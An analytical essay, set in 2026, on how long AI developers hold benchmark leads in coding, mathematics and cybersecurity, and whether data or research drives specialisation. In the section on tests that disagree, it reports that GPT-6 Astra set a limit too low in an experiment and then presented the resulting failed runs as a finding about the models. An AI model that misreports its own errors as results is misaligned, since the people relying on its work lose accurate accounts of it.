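The record so far gives Depue little support. Rivals took 352 days to match GPT-4, when every company trained on much the same public text. They took a median of 78 days to match the leading models OpenAI released afterwards, while spending on private data grew quickly. If exclusive data were already producing lasting overall leads, rivals should have taken longer to catch up, not less time. The open models' lag did rise, from three months to four, but that is a small change in a rough measurement. An index that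 averages many fields could also hide a long lead in one of them, which is where a lead should appear if the data explanation is right.

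## Leads in coding, mathematics and cybersecurity

If leads come from data, a company that invests heavily in one field should lead there, and should keep that lead for longer than companies usually keep an overall lead. Coding, mathematics and cybersecurity are good fields for checking this because companies publish many scores in all three. They also include Depue's main examples, which are OpenAI's lead in mathematics and Anthropic's in cybersecurity.

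### Coding since Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Anthropic's reputation for coding dates from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In October 2024, an updated version fixed 49% of the 500 software faults in SWE-bench Verified, and Anthropic said no other public model had done as well. The companies' launch announcements give these scores for models that later raised the record:

| Date | Model | Company | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
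| 24 February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 62.3% |
| 25 March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 63.8% |
| 16 April 2025 | o3 | OpenAI | 69.1% |
| 22 May 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic | 72.7% |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI | 74.9% |
| 29 September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 77.2% |
| 19 November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | OpenAI | 77.9% |
| 24 November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 80.9% |

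First place passed between companies seven times in nine months. Anthropic lost it three times and took it back within two months each time. Some of the margins mean little, because each company ran the test with its own tools. GPT-5 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 by only 0.4 points, and OpenAI had left out 23 of the 500 tasks.

Anthropic then kept the lead for longer. Nobody clearly beat Opus 4.5 until April 2026, when Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9%. But OpenAI had stopped reporting results on the test in February, arguing that faulty tasks and leaked solutions had made it unreliable.

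Results on other tests conflicted. MEO Advisors' *AA Coding Index* (2026) lists Artificial Analysis scores as of 7 June 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 59.1, and Anthropic's best model, Claude Opus 4.8, was third with 56.7. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 two days later. According to Leodex's *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5*, Fable 5 solved 80.3% of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set of software tasks, and GPT-5.5 solved 58.6%. On the ECI, the two models were less than three points apart.

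### A lasting strength without a lasting lead

The single-field versions of the ECI show a steadier pattern in how good each company's models are at coding relative to their own general level. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that these versions keep each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index but estimate a model's capability only from its scores in one field. A model that scores higher on the software version than on the general one is therefore unusually good at software compared with other language models.

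Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that Claude models have scored higher on the software version in most generations, including recent ones. This fits the second component in Epoch AI's benchmark statistics, which separates Claude models from OpenAI's. In September, as the data explanation predicts, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 still led GPT-6 Astra by three points in software, although Astra had taken the overall lead.

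The margin was small, though, equal to about two and a half months of progress at the frontier's recent rate. It was also not visible on every test. OpenAI published these scores when it launched Astra:

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 57.9% | 55.8% | 52.6% | 19.1% |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 74.1% | 67.4% | 73.7% | 73.8% |
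| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 53.3% | 50.9% | 53.4% | 43.6% |
| Coding Agent Index v1.4 | 67.0 | – | 68.1 | 61.2 |

OpenAI called Astra the best model for software engineering to date, but Claude Opus 5 scored very slightly higher on FrontierCode and one point higher on Artificial Analysis's Coding Agent Index. For FrontierCode, OpenAI gave Astra instructions to write clean code and avoid unnecessary test files, similar to those its coding product uses. A few days later, Artificial Analysis scored Astra two points above Opus 5 and level with Fable 5.1 on a newer version of the index.

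"Coding" is too broad a term for these abilities. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash matched Astra on DeepSWE but scored a third as high on Terminal-Bench, where a model works through a text command line.

By November, Google had caught up on at least one measure. Artificial Analysis found that Gemini 4 Neon did about as well as Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 as a coding agent, at about half the cost per task. But Kan and colleagues think Google is still decisively behind in nearly all the fields their GDPx benchmark covers, which include software engineering. They also call OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra bad at software engineering, even though it ranks first on GDPx as a whole.

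### Why Anthropic is strong at coding

General research and computing power can't easily explain why Claude models are better at software than at other things, since both tend to produce broad leads. They may still explain much of the models' absolute coding ability. In July 2026, The Decoder reported that Fable 5 led all six of Artificial Analysis' industry indices, so whatever put it ahead helped well beyond software.

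Anthropic released its own coding tool, Claude Code, in February 2025, four months after Claude 3.5 Sonnet set its coding record. Feedback from the tool therefore didn't start the pattern, though it may well have helped since. Before Claude Code's release, companies such as Cursor were already selling coding tools that used Claude, and Anthropic could have learned from their complaints without receiving their data.

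That leaves training data and staff attention, which are much harder to separate. Anthropic concentrated on coding, so it presumably bought more programming tasks and had more people thinking about how to use them. If exclusive data were the main cause, rivals would probably need a long time to catch up. Google went from seven points behind Opus 5 on the Coding Agent Index in September to roughly level with Anthropic's best models in November. But its September model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, belonged to Google's cheaper line, so some of that gain probably came from comparing a larger model in November.

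Kan and colleagues find OpenAI's latest models extremely unpleasant to work with. They suspect the cause is very heavy reinforcement learning combined with poor examples in the supervised stage before it. If they are right, OpenAI's weakness is partly a shortage of good data, which money and attention could fix quickly.

### What the Codex models reveal about transfer

OpenAI responded to Anthropic with a line of coding models. The first, codex-1, was a version of o3 that OpenAI tuned for software work. It scored 72.1% on SWE-bench Verified in May 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4 beat it by 0.6 points within a week. GPT-5-Codex, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and others followed.

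The most useful of them as evidence is GPT-5.3 Codex, from 5 February 2026. OpenAI sold it as a coding model, but its score on the general ECI was among the highest in the world:

| Model | Release | General ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 153.8 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 154.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155.6 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | 155.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 156.2 |

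GPT-5.3 Codex scored two points higher than GPT-5.2, so training for coding can't have used up much of the capacity that other skills needed.

This doesn't necessarily mean that practice in coding made the model better at everything. OpenAI said it had combined the coding ability of GPT-5.2-Codex with the reasoning and professional knowledge of GPT-5.2, so the model's training wasn't limited to code. The ECI also includes many programming benchmarks, so a model that improves only at programming still gets a higher "general" score.

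GPT-5.4, a general model, came out a month later. On the June list from MEO Advisors, it scored 57.2 for coding against 53.1 for GPT-5.3 Codex. OpenAI's specialist model lost its advantage in coding to the company's own general model almost immediately. This is consistent with the data explanation, because OpenAI could train GPT-5.4 on the same programming tasks. But it suggests that "Codex" described how OpenAI sold the model more than a distinct set of abilities.

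### Mathematics and the Olympiad

OpenAI's reputation in mathematics began with o1, which did far better than GPT-4o on competition problems. Google DeepMind had instead built two specialised systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2. Together they solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, after people had translated the problems into a formal language.

At the 2025 Olympiad, both companies used language models that read the problems in English and wrote proofs within the contest's time limit. Each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 out of 42 points, enough for a gold medal.

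OpenAI said it had used an experimental general-purpose reasoning model, which succeeded because of advances in reinforcement learning and in using computing power at answer time rather than methods specific to the contest. Google, whereas OpenAI described a general-purpose model, used a version of Gemini Deep Think trained with extra reinforcement learning on theorem-proving data, and gave it a collection of good solutions and some general advice on Olympiad problems.

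The equal scores therefore aren't evidence that either data or research matters more. Google's result shows that targeted data can produce a gold medal, while OpenAI's account suggests that such data isn't essential. But even a general-purpose model was probably trained on a huge number of maths problems, and OpenAI didn't publish its training data.

### FrontierMath in 2026

Some FrontierMath problems can take specialists days to solve, and the hardest group is called Tier 4. According to Epoch AI, Google's Gemini 3 Pro set a record of 19% on Tier 4 in November 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro raised the record to 31% in January 2026.

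OpenAI had unusual access to this test because it had commissioned the benchmark and could see 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems with their solutions. This doesn't seem to have helped GPT-5.2 Pro, which solved 10 of the 20 problems that Epoch AI had kept back but only 5 of the 28 that OpenAI could see.

By September, the best models had nearly exhausted a revised version of Tier 4. OpenAI gave these scores:

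| Model | Released | FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 87.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 83.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | by September 2026 | 87.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 97.6% |

The percentages are consistent with a set of 41 problems, of which Astra would have solved 40 and Fable 5.1 would have solved 36. A difference of four problems is weak evidence of a large lead. Before Astra, Anthropic's June model had scored higher than OpenAI's July model.

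These figures don't fit well with Depue's mid-2026 claim that OpenAI was "significantly ahead" in mathematics. Depue may have been thinking of unreleased models or of original research, which FrontierMath doesn't measure. But Epoch AI had also noticed in May that Claude's weakness in mathematics might be shrinking. In mathematics, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 scored within a point of their general level, whereas earlier models had fallen further below theirs.

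Astra's record mathematics score on the ECI then gave OpenAI a clearer lead. But a perfect or nearly perfect test score can't show how much more a model could do, so original research became a better guide to ability.

### New theorems from three companies

Before its launch, Astra helped OpenAI improve a well-known result about prime numbers. Mathematicians had shown that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart, and Julia Stadlmann had recently reduced this bound to 240. OpenAI reduced it to 186.

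In November, an OpenAI model produced a proof about Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind the forces inside atomic nuclei. Linford (2026), in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work*, reports that physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed the computer-checked version, while the 1,147-page written proof had not been released. On 4 December, according to GeekRadar, a set of papers from an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology.

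Anthropic's models were also proving new results. Linford's *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* reports that a research system from the company PSI, running on an unreleased Anthropic model, took three days to prove a conjecture about quantum computing that had been open for 18 years. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2, which anyone can use, solved two open problems in theoretical physics.

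According to Linford's *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust*, Anthropic also built a machine-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Andrew Wiles had already proved the theorem in the 1990s, so this tested the model's ability to write a very long, exact argument rather than to discover one.

Google DeepMind joined them on 2 December. Radar Digital reported that a team of AI agents using an internal version of Gemini 4 had proved a case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture in number theory, with guidance from the mathematician Carlo Pagano.

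OpenAI has the most famous results, so it probably still led in mathematics in early December, but by then its rivals could do comparable work. A list of theorems is a poor way to rank the companies, because they chose different problems and may have used very different amounts of computing power and human help. On such a list, a company that tried a hundred problems and solved one would look the same as a company that tried only that one.

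Product feedback is the easiest cause to discount in mathematics, since few customers need new theorems. Exclusive data is also a weak candidate, because developers can produce maths tasks fairly easily and check answers automatically. Staff attention probably matters a lot, because a developer has to choose to put researchers and chips on prime gaps when customers are paying for software. OpenAI credits Astra to years of research and "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment", but that explanation doesn't show how much of the work went into mathematics.

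### Cybersecurity

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations instead of releasing it publicly, because it was so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Mythos Preview scored 83% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known weaknesses, compared with 67% for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic also asked both models to turn faults in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times.

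Epoch AI's cybersecurity version of the ECI puts Anthropic's lead in perspective. Mantell and Stewart give these scores:

| Model | Release | Cyber ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 157 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 165 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 162 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 171 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | by October 2026 | 171 |

Anthropic led OpenAI's GPT-5.4 by eight points, but OpenAI cut the gap to three in the same month. By October the companies were level. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of these scores come from only a few tests.

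Astra does much better in OpenAI's own figures, scoring 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known weaknesses into working attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5% and Claude Opus 5 scored 70%. On ExploitGym, a similar test, Astra scored 42%, while Fable 5.1 and Sol scored about 30%. OpenAI tested Astra without its usual safeguards and compared it with Anthropic's public models, not with the Mythos versions that Anthropic reserves for vetted users. The scores therefore don't show that OpenAI had overtaken Anthropic's best models.

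Astra might have learned about old weaknesses from its training text, so OpenAI also built a version of ExploitBench from weaknesses discovered between June and August 2026. Astra scored 39% on this version, compared with 100% on the original, and Sol scored 5.5%, compared with 78.5%.

The lower scores suggest that knowledge of past weaknesses had helped both models, although the new weaknesses may also have been harder. Such knowledge can't explain much of Astra's improvement over Sol, because Astra did about seven times as well as Sol on the new weaknesses. Astra also found and used two weaknesses that nobody had known about.

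### Training for hacking, or a by-product of coding?

Depue thinks focused data collection produced Anthropic's lead in cybersecurity. But Anthropic said it hadn't explicitly trained Mythos Preview for its cybersecurity abilities, and that they followed from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently.

The other scores fit Anthropic's account fairly well. Mythos Preview improved on Opus 4.6 by 24 points on SWE-Bench Pro, which does not test the ability to attack software, and by 16 points on CyberGym. In October, Astra and Opus 5.5 each scored 171 in cybersecurity and 169 overall. If one company had invested far more in cybersecurity than the other, its model's cybersecurity score would probably be further above its overall score.

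But "general improvements in coding" may themselves come from data. A model that has practised on hundreds of thousands of programming tasks has learned to read unfamiliar code, notice faults and test its own work, all of which an attacker needs to do. The disagreement with Depue would then be only about which data mattered. Anthropic may also prefer to describe a dangerous ability as a side effect rather than as something it set out to build.

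OpenAI doesn't say in its announcement why Astra improved so much at hacking. Astra also outscored Sol by 65% to 22% on a test of scientific work at the command line, 41% to 18% on office automation, and 96% to 74% on finding details in very long documents. Gains on such different tasks in a single release look more like the result of a general advance than of buying hacking tasks for training. However, OpenAI lists "targeted training for professional environments" among the reasons for Astra's office skills, so it evidently combined general improvements with targeted training.

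In cybersecurity, the evidence counts against product feedback and narrow, secret data as the main causes of a lead. It doesn't distinguish between general research and large amounts of programming practice, because either would improve a model's coding and hacking together.

### Different leaders on different tests

Comparisons between fields are only as good as the tests behind them, and in late 2026 tests often disagreed about which company was ahead:

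| Test | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| GDPx | GPT-6.2 Astra, 19.3% | Fable 5.2, 16.4% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | GPT-6.2 Astra, 70.3% | Fable 5.2, 79% |
| Epoch AI's own work | GPT-6.2 Astra, 65% | Fable 5.2, 82% |
| Remote Labor Index | GPT-6 Astra, about 21% | Fable 5.2, 41.3% |

ARC-AGI-3 measures how well a model works out the rules of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. Scores can depend more on how testers connect the model to the puzzles than on which model they use. In October 2026, EconoTimes reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% in the standard setup but 99.9% in one adapted for OpenAI's models. OpenAI says the adapted version changes two settings to resemble normal use more closely, and that neither change is specific to the puzzles. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in the adapted setup, although Anthropic leads by nine points in the standard one.

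The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on 240 real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. Anthropic published the scores in the table when it launched Fable 5.2. They compare its new model with OpenAI's previous one, which probably exaggerates the difference between the companies. But Anthropic's Opus 5.5 also scored about 21%, even though it was level with GPT-6 Astra on the ECI. Whatever improved in Fable 5.2 helped far more with freelance projects than a five-point rise on a general index like the ECI would suggest.

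Results on Epoch AI's test of its own work changed just as abruptly. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both met 65% of the standards Epoch would apply to an employee. In November, Hong found that GPT-6.2 Astra still met 65%, while Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two models roughly tied on the ECI.

The October test had only 11 tasks and allowed one attempt at each, so luck may account for some of the gap, but the mistakes are still informative. GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment in which 22% of the runs returned no answer because it had set a limit too low, then reported these failures as a finding about the models. Benchmarks with a single correct answer rarely test whether a model notices serious errors in its own experiment.

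Scores on two tests of similar work can move in opposite directions. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6 Astra scored about 90 points higher than Sol on AA-Briefcase, which sets long office projects, but about 45 points lower on GDPval-AA, which covers tasks from 44 occupations. On GDPval-AA, Astra took 24 steps per task, compared with 45 for Sol and 60 for Fable 5.1. Astra may have stopped too early on tasks it could have done better.

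Refusals also distort rankings. Kan and colleagues found that Gemini 4 Neon was the best model at biology, but think this is probably because OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refuse more of the tasks. A company can therefore appear to lead a sensitive field because its safeguards are weaker. Kan and colleagues also say safety filters reduced the cybersecurity scores of Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

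Changes to a general index can also create or remove a lead. On the version of Artificial Analysis' index that OpenAI cited at Astra's launch, Fable 5.1 led Astra by 65.7 to 61.2. Within days, Artificial Analysis announced the version after next, on which both models scored 53. A large enough lead in one domain can also produce an overall lead on such an index. Coding makes up a quarter of a later version, according to Artificial Analysis, so an eight-point advantage in coding adds two points to a company's overall score.

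One of the larger gaps was in video games, where few companies would pay for a lead. Mantell and Stewart report that two OpenAI models won 17% and 20% of runs at the hardest level of Slay the Spire in October, while the other models tested won almost none. Astra also won 35% at the hardest level of the sequel, which was much less familiar to it because it came out in 2026. The lead seems to come more from a general ability to plan and use a computer than from practice on the game, although OpenAI may have trained on similar games.

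### How long domain leads last

On SWE-bench Verified, seven leads began and ended between February and November 2025. They lasted 5 to 77 days, with a median of 36. On the ECI, the company leads that began and ended between Claude 3 Opus and GPT-5.2 Pro lasted a median of 72 days. Leads in coding were therefore typically shorter than overall leads, which is the opposite of what the data explanation predicts.

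Anthropic's next coding lead was much longer. It lasted at least from November 2025 to April 2026 on SWE-bench Verified, although OpenAI had stopped reporting scores for part of that time. On other coding tests, OpenAI was sometimes ahead by June.

The leads in mathematics were also short. Google held the FrontierMath Tier 4 record for about two months after November 2025. Among the models OpenAI listed, Fable 5 and then Fable 5.1 held first place on the revised version for about three months, until Astra took it.

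Anthropic's lead in cybersecurity lasted up to five months, from Mythos Preview in April to Astra in September. It may have lasted longer than most because Anthropic restricted access to the model, so rivals couldn't distil it. But if Anthropic is right that these abilities came from progress in coding, rivals would have gained them through their own progress in coding, without distillation.

None of these leads lasted close to two years, but Anthropic's relative strength in software did. Claude models stayed better at coding than their general level would predict, even as first place moved between developers. Exclusive data could explain this pattern, but so could a company consistently giving coding its best people and priority in its budget. The second explanation is more likely because rivals can catch up within months, at least in skills that automatic tests can check.

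## What each explanation implies for specialisation

Whether AI developers specialise depends partly on how much a company's effort in one field also helps it in others. This can overturn either of the natural predictions, that leads from data produce specialists and that leads from research put one company ahead in everything. A small model with invented numbers illustrates this.

### Two developers and two fields

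Suppose two developers each have 100 units of effort, which stands for money, staff and computing power together. Developer A puts 80 units into code and 20 into mathematics, and developer B does the reverse. A developer's score in a field is its effort there plus a share, t, of its effort in the other field:

A's code score = 80 + 20t

A's maths score = 20 + 80t

B's scores are the same with the fields swapped. The share t represents transfer, so the gap between A's two scores is 60(1 − t). Now suppose that A makes a research advance that multiplies both its scores by m. It overtakes B in mathematics if

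m > (4 + t) / (1 + 4t)

| Transfer (t) | A's code score | A's maths score | Gap | Factor A needs to lead in maths too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 20 | 60 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 85 | 40 | 45 | 2.1 |
| 0.5 | 90 | 60 | 30 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 98 | 92 | 6 | 1.07 |

A general advance therefore puts A ahead in both fields only if the advance is very large or transfer is already high. Rivals took a median of 78 days to match OpenAI's leading models, which gives a rough sense of scale. If software efficiency improves sixfold a year, 78 days of progress multiplies it by about 1.5. An advance of that size would put A ahead in both fields if half of its effort in code also helped its mathematics, but not if only a quarter did.

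The advance also leaves A's profile unchanged, since its code score still exceeds its maths score by the same proportion. Research can change which company leads without changing what each is relatively good at. Anthropic's record in software looks like an example, because its models stayed unusually good at coding while first place moved between companies.

The model leaves out several things that matter. For example, if scores rose with the square root of effort and there were no transfer between subjects, A would need a factor of only 2, because B's extra effort in mathematics would have raised its score less. Transfer also varies between pairs of subjects, and in some experiments practice in one subject made an AI model worse at another. Some data isn't for sale at any price, so a company may be unable to turn effort into a better score. A larger budget also has the same effect in this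 model as a research advance.

The biggest omission is that A can change how it divides its effort. Suppose there is no transfer and A's advance is worth a factor of 1.5. If A puts 54 units into mathematics and 46 into code, it scores 81 and 69, which beats B's 80 and 20. But A's code score used to be 80, so its programming customers would get a worse model than before. With a factor of 2, A could put 41 units into mathematics and 59 into code and score 82 and 118, overtaking B in mathematics while also improving at code. Specialisation therefore lasts only if something stops the stronger company from moving its effort, such as customers it doesn't want to disappoint, staff who know only one field, or data it can't get.

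### Does an advantage spread, and can rivals copy it?

The contrast between data and research conflates whether an advantage in one field spreads to others with whether rivals can copy it. Practising on programming tasks, which are data, can also improve a model's mathematics, while a research technique for proving theorems may be useless for drafting contracts. Rivals copied OpenAI's reasoning method within months, but they may never get the records of how people use Google Docs.

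| | Rivals copy it within months | Rivals can't copy it |
|---|---|---|
| **It spreads to most fields** | One company after another leads at nearly everything | One company leads at nearly everything for years |
| **It stays in one field** | Companies lead in different fields but often swap places | Each company keeps a field of its own |

When an advantage is broad and easy to copy, as o1's was, companies sell similar models and compete on price and release dates. Customers have good reason to avoid long contracts, because the best model will soon come from someone else. A company can survive without discovering much if it copies quickly and cheaply.

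A broad advantage that nobody can copy would produce something close to a monopoly. Rivals would be left with customers who couldn't afford the leader's model or weren't allowed to use it. Nothing like this has happened so far. GPT-4's 352-day lead came closest, and it probably owed a lot to computing power, which rivals could eventually buy.

When advantages are narrow and easy to copy, the lead changes often, as it did on SWE-bench Verified in 2025, when first place passed between companies seven times in nine months. The companies look specialised on any given day but much the same over a year. They have to keep buying new tasks to stay level, which benefits vendors that supply several companies.

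Developers become lasting specialists only if their advantages are both narrow and hard to copy. A hospital might then buy from one developer and a law firm from another, and each developer could charge a high price in its own field. Depue predicts this outcome in calling data a moat, but the prediction holds only if rivals cannot obtain equivalent data.

### Sutskever and Patel on niches

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the research company SSI, expects there to be specialists even if models can learn anything. In a November 2025 episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, he and Dwarkesh Patel discussed a future model that learns on the job as people do. Patel asked why the first company to build one wouldn't keep all the gains.

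Sutskever replied that rivals would produce something similar, as they had after earlier advances, and that competition would push prices down. Companies would then compete by specialising. One might be much better at some complicated area of business, another at a different area and a third at litigation.

Patel objected that a model that learns like a person could learn the other companies' specialities too. Sutskever agreed, but said a company would have used a huge amount of computing power and experience to become phenomenal at one thing, and others wouldn't want to start from the beginning. Patel answered that specialisation then requires many companies to get such a model at the same time. If one company got it first, it could set a copy to learn every job in the economy. Sutskever called this "a valid argument" but had a strong intuition that things wouldn't go that way.

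Whether a company would repeat a rival's learning depends on the size of the market. Suppose, with invented numbers, that learning litigation costs $10 billion. A single supplier would earn $15 billion before that cost, but two would earn only $6 billion each because they would undercut each other. The first company would make a profit of $5 billion, but a second would lose $4 billion, so the second would stay out. If the market were ten times as large and the cost of learning the same, the second company would make $50 billion and would enter.

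Coding is that kind of market. OpenAI and Google both saw how much Anthropic had invested in coding and decided to do the same. Sutskever's argument is more convincing for small, difficult fields, but copying weakens it even there. If a second company could learn litigation for $3 billion by training on the first company's answers, it would make a $3 billion profit in the smaller market.

Patel's objection is the better argument in principle, but it works only if the first company has a long enough head start. *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, describes a scenario in which 1,000 people in each job record their screens and wear head cameras. In four months, they would collect about 300 years of experience per job. Google needed a little over six months to overtake OpenAI's first reasoning models, so a similar head start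 might be enough for one company to learn a great many jobs.

That assumes the workers and their employers cooperate, and Forethought notes that companies selling AI to businesses now win customers by promising never to train on their data. The first company could therefore learn quickly where it had access and hardly at all elsewhere. If each developer had different partners, they might still specialise, but because of their contracts rather than because learning is expensive.

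Sutskever agrees with Depue that shared pretraining data has kept current models similar. He thinks differences are starting to emerge because each company designs its own reinforcement learning.

### What customers want

Customers gain from specialised models only if they can easily use more than one. In the model of developers A and B, consider a customer whose work is half code and half mathematics. With no transfer, either developer's model scores 50 on average, while sending each task to the better model raises the average to 80. The gain from using both is 30(1 − t) points, so it falls to 22.5 points when t is 0.25 and 3 points when t is 0.9. If skills transfer well, a second supplier is hardly worth another contract and another security review.

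Many jobs also mix skills within a single task. An assistant for a financial analyst may have to read a contract, build a spreadsheet and write a program that updates it. If the result is only as good as the weakest part, and there is no transfer, A's model and B's are each worth 20 to this customer. A developer that divided its effort equally would offer a model worth 50. The customer could pass parts of the job between specialised models, but each would have to understand what the others had done.

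A large developer also has little reason to leave a valuable field to its rivals. SemiAnalysis credits coding and agent tasks with taking Anthropic to more than $65 billion in annualised revenue, so OpenAI is unlikely to give up on coding. Anthropic is unlikely to give up on mathematics, since AI research depends on it. The two companies are more likely to differ in how much they invest in each field and how good their teams are.

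The predictions change considerably if the companies differ only mildly in emphasis. If A splits its effort 60 to 40 instead of 80 to 20, and B again does the reverse, an advance worth a factor of 1.5 lets A catch up with B in mathematics even without transfer. If t is 0.25, a factor of about 1.3 is enough. Ordinary research advances would then keep changing which company leads in a subject, though each company would stay somewhat better at its favourite subject than at the other.

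### Specialist developers and specialist models

Smaller developers have more reason to specialise, because they can't afford to compete everywhere. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects companies that release open models to specialise. In May 2026, he argued in his newsletter, Interconnects, that the business environment was already quietly driving Chinese companies to do so. He expected open models to do automated work inside businesses and other low-cost jobs, and the best closed models to remain the main tools for skilled office work.

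Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* gives a reason why breadth favours rich companies. Progress at the frontier now comes mostly from combining many small and medium-sized improvements, which depend on good infrastructure. Organisations do well if they can take on more kinds of work without losing quality, but doing so is extremely expensive. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) accordingly predicts that open models will fall behind in some areas, but not necessarily all.

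Months earlier, in a passage quoted by Willison (2025), Lambert noted that many Chinese companies had needed only six months to come close to the best open models. He said it remained to be seen whether they could offer something in a niche that users really wanted.

So far, the most successful open developers have entered the largest market instead of finding a niche. SemiAnalysis reported in August 2026 that two open models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, could do many of the coding and agent tasks that had made Anthropic rich. It contrasted them with DeepSeek's R1, which it said nobody used for economically valuable work. This suggests that open developers may specialise by price, selling cheaper models for the same work, rather than by subject, though it doesn't refute Lambert's forecast, which covers several years.

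The largest developers have mostly specialised by offering extra models alongside a general one, without giving up any field. OpenAI made its Codex models for programming, and in April 2026 it launched GPT-Rosalind for drug discovery, genomics and protein engineering, at first only for approved customers such as Amgen and Moderna.

Specialised versions of a model may become much more common. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. One said that fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model to a particular use, needs little computing power and that the main constraint is skilled people. If AI systems could do that work, a company might produce specialised versions for hundreds of fields. Customers would see many specialised models, but the same one or two developers could have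 made them all.

Developers might also enter industries themselves. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) suggests that the best plan for Anthropic or OpenAI may be to take over carefully chosen industries one at a time and run them from end to end. Depue likewise proposes buying whole companies for their data, or running companies at a loss to collect it. A developer that owned a chain of accounting firms would have practice data that rivals couldn't buy from a vendor. Two developers that started with different industries might stay specialised for years, but only until one entered the other's industry.

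### From a lead in coding to a lead in everything

A lead in coding could become a general lead even if coding practice taught a model nothing about other subjects. The argument runs:

1. A company buys or builds better programming tasks and gets the best coding model.
2. Its researchers use the model to run more experiments and finish them sooner.
3. They discover better training methods faster than their rivals do.
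4. Those methods improve the company's next model in every field.

The data explanation would then be right about where the lead began, and the research explanation about how it spread.

There is good evidence that AI speeds up the programming. In a note that METR (2026) published in July, Thomas Kwa starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Researchers do other things besides coding, so their research hasn't necessarily become eight times as fast. If they used to spend half their time on code, a standard economic formula (Cobb–Douglas) gives

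increase in research output = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

Kwa concludes that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output, assuming the new code is as good and concise as the old. Others at METR disagree with the analysis. If the rest of the job, such as deciding what to test, is a strict bottleneck, researchers could at most double their output by spending all their time on it, even if coding took no time. They would then need only twice as much code, so most of an eightfold increase would be wasted. One reader described something similar in product work, where a team could test more ideas but found good ones about as often as before.

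### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines whether overall progress has sped up. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR's team spent 11 weeks studying internal scores, computing power, staffing and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the explanation, and it tentatively attributes 80% of the acceleration to AI.

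The estimate is very uncertain. Lorica gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and the estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check its strength.

Doubling overall progress requires a much greater increase in what researchers get done, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains. Cotra works at METR but wasn't involved in the assessment. Models improve because of better methods and because of more training compute. If each used to supply half the progress and compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast to double the total. Like Tadepalli, Cotra treats discovery as depending on both labour and experimental compute. If the two matter equally,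 then with the same chips, tripling the rate of discovery takes nine times the labour:

(labour)^0.5 = 3, so labour = 9

Cotra allows for a range of four to nine, and adds that discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out, which raises the current figure to perhaps ten. Anthropic's staff informally estimate that internal models make them about 12 times as productive. It is encouraging that the two figures are close, but people are poor judges of their own productivity. Tadepalli's lower estimate of AI's share of the acceleration would also reduce the figure.

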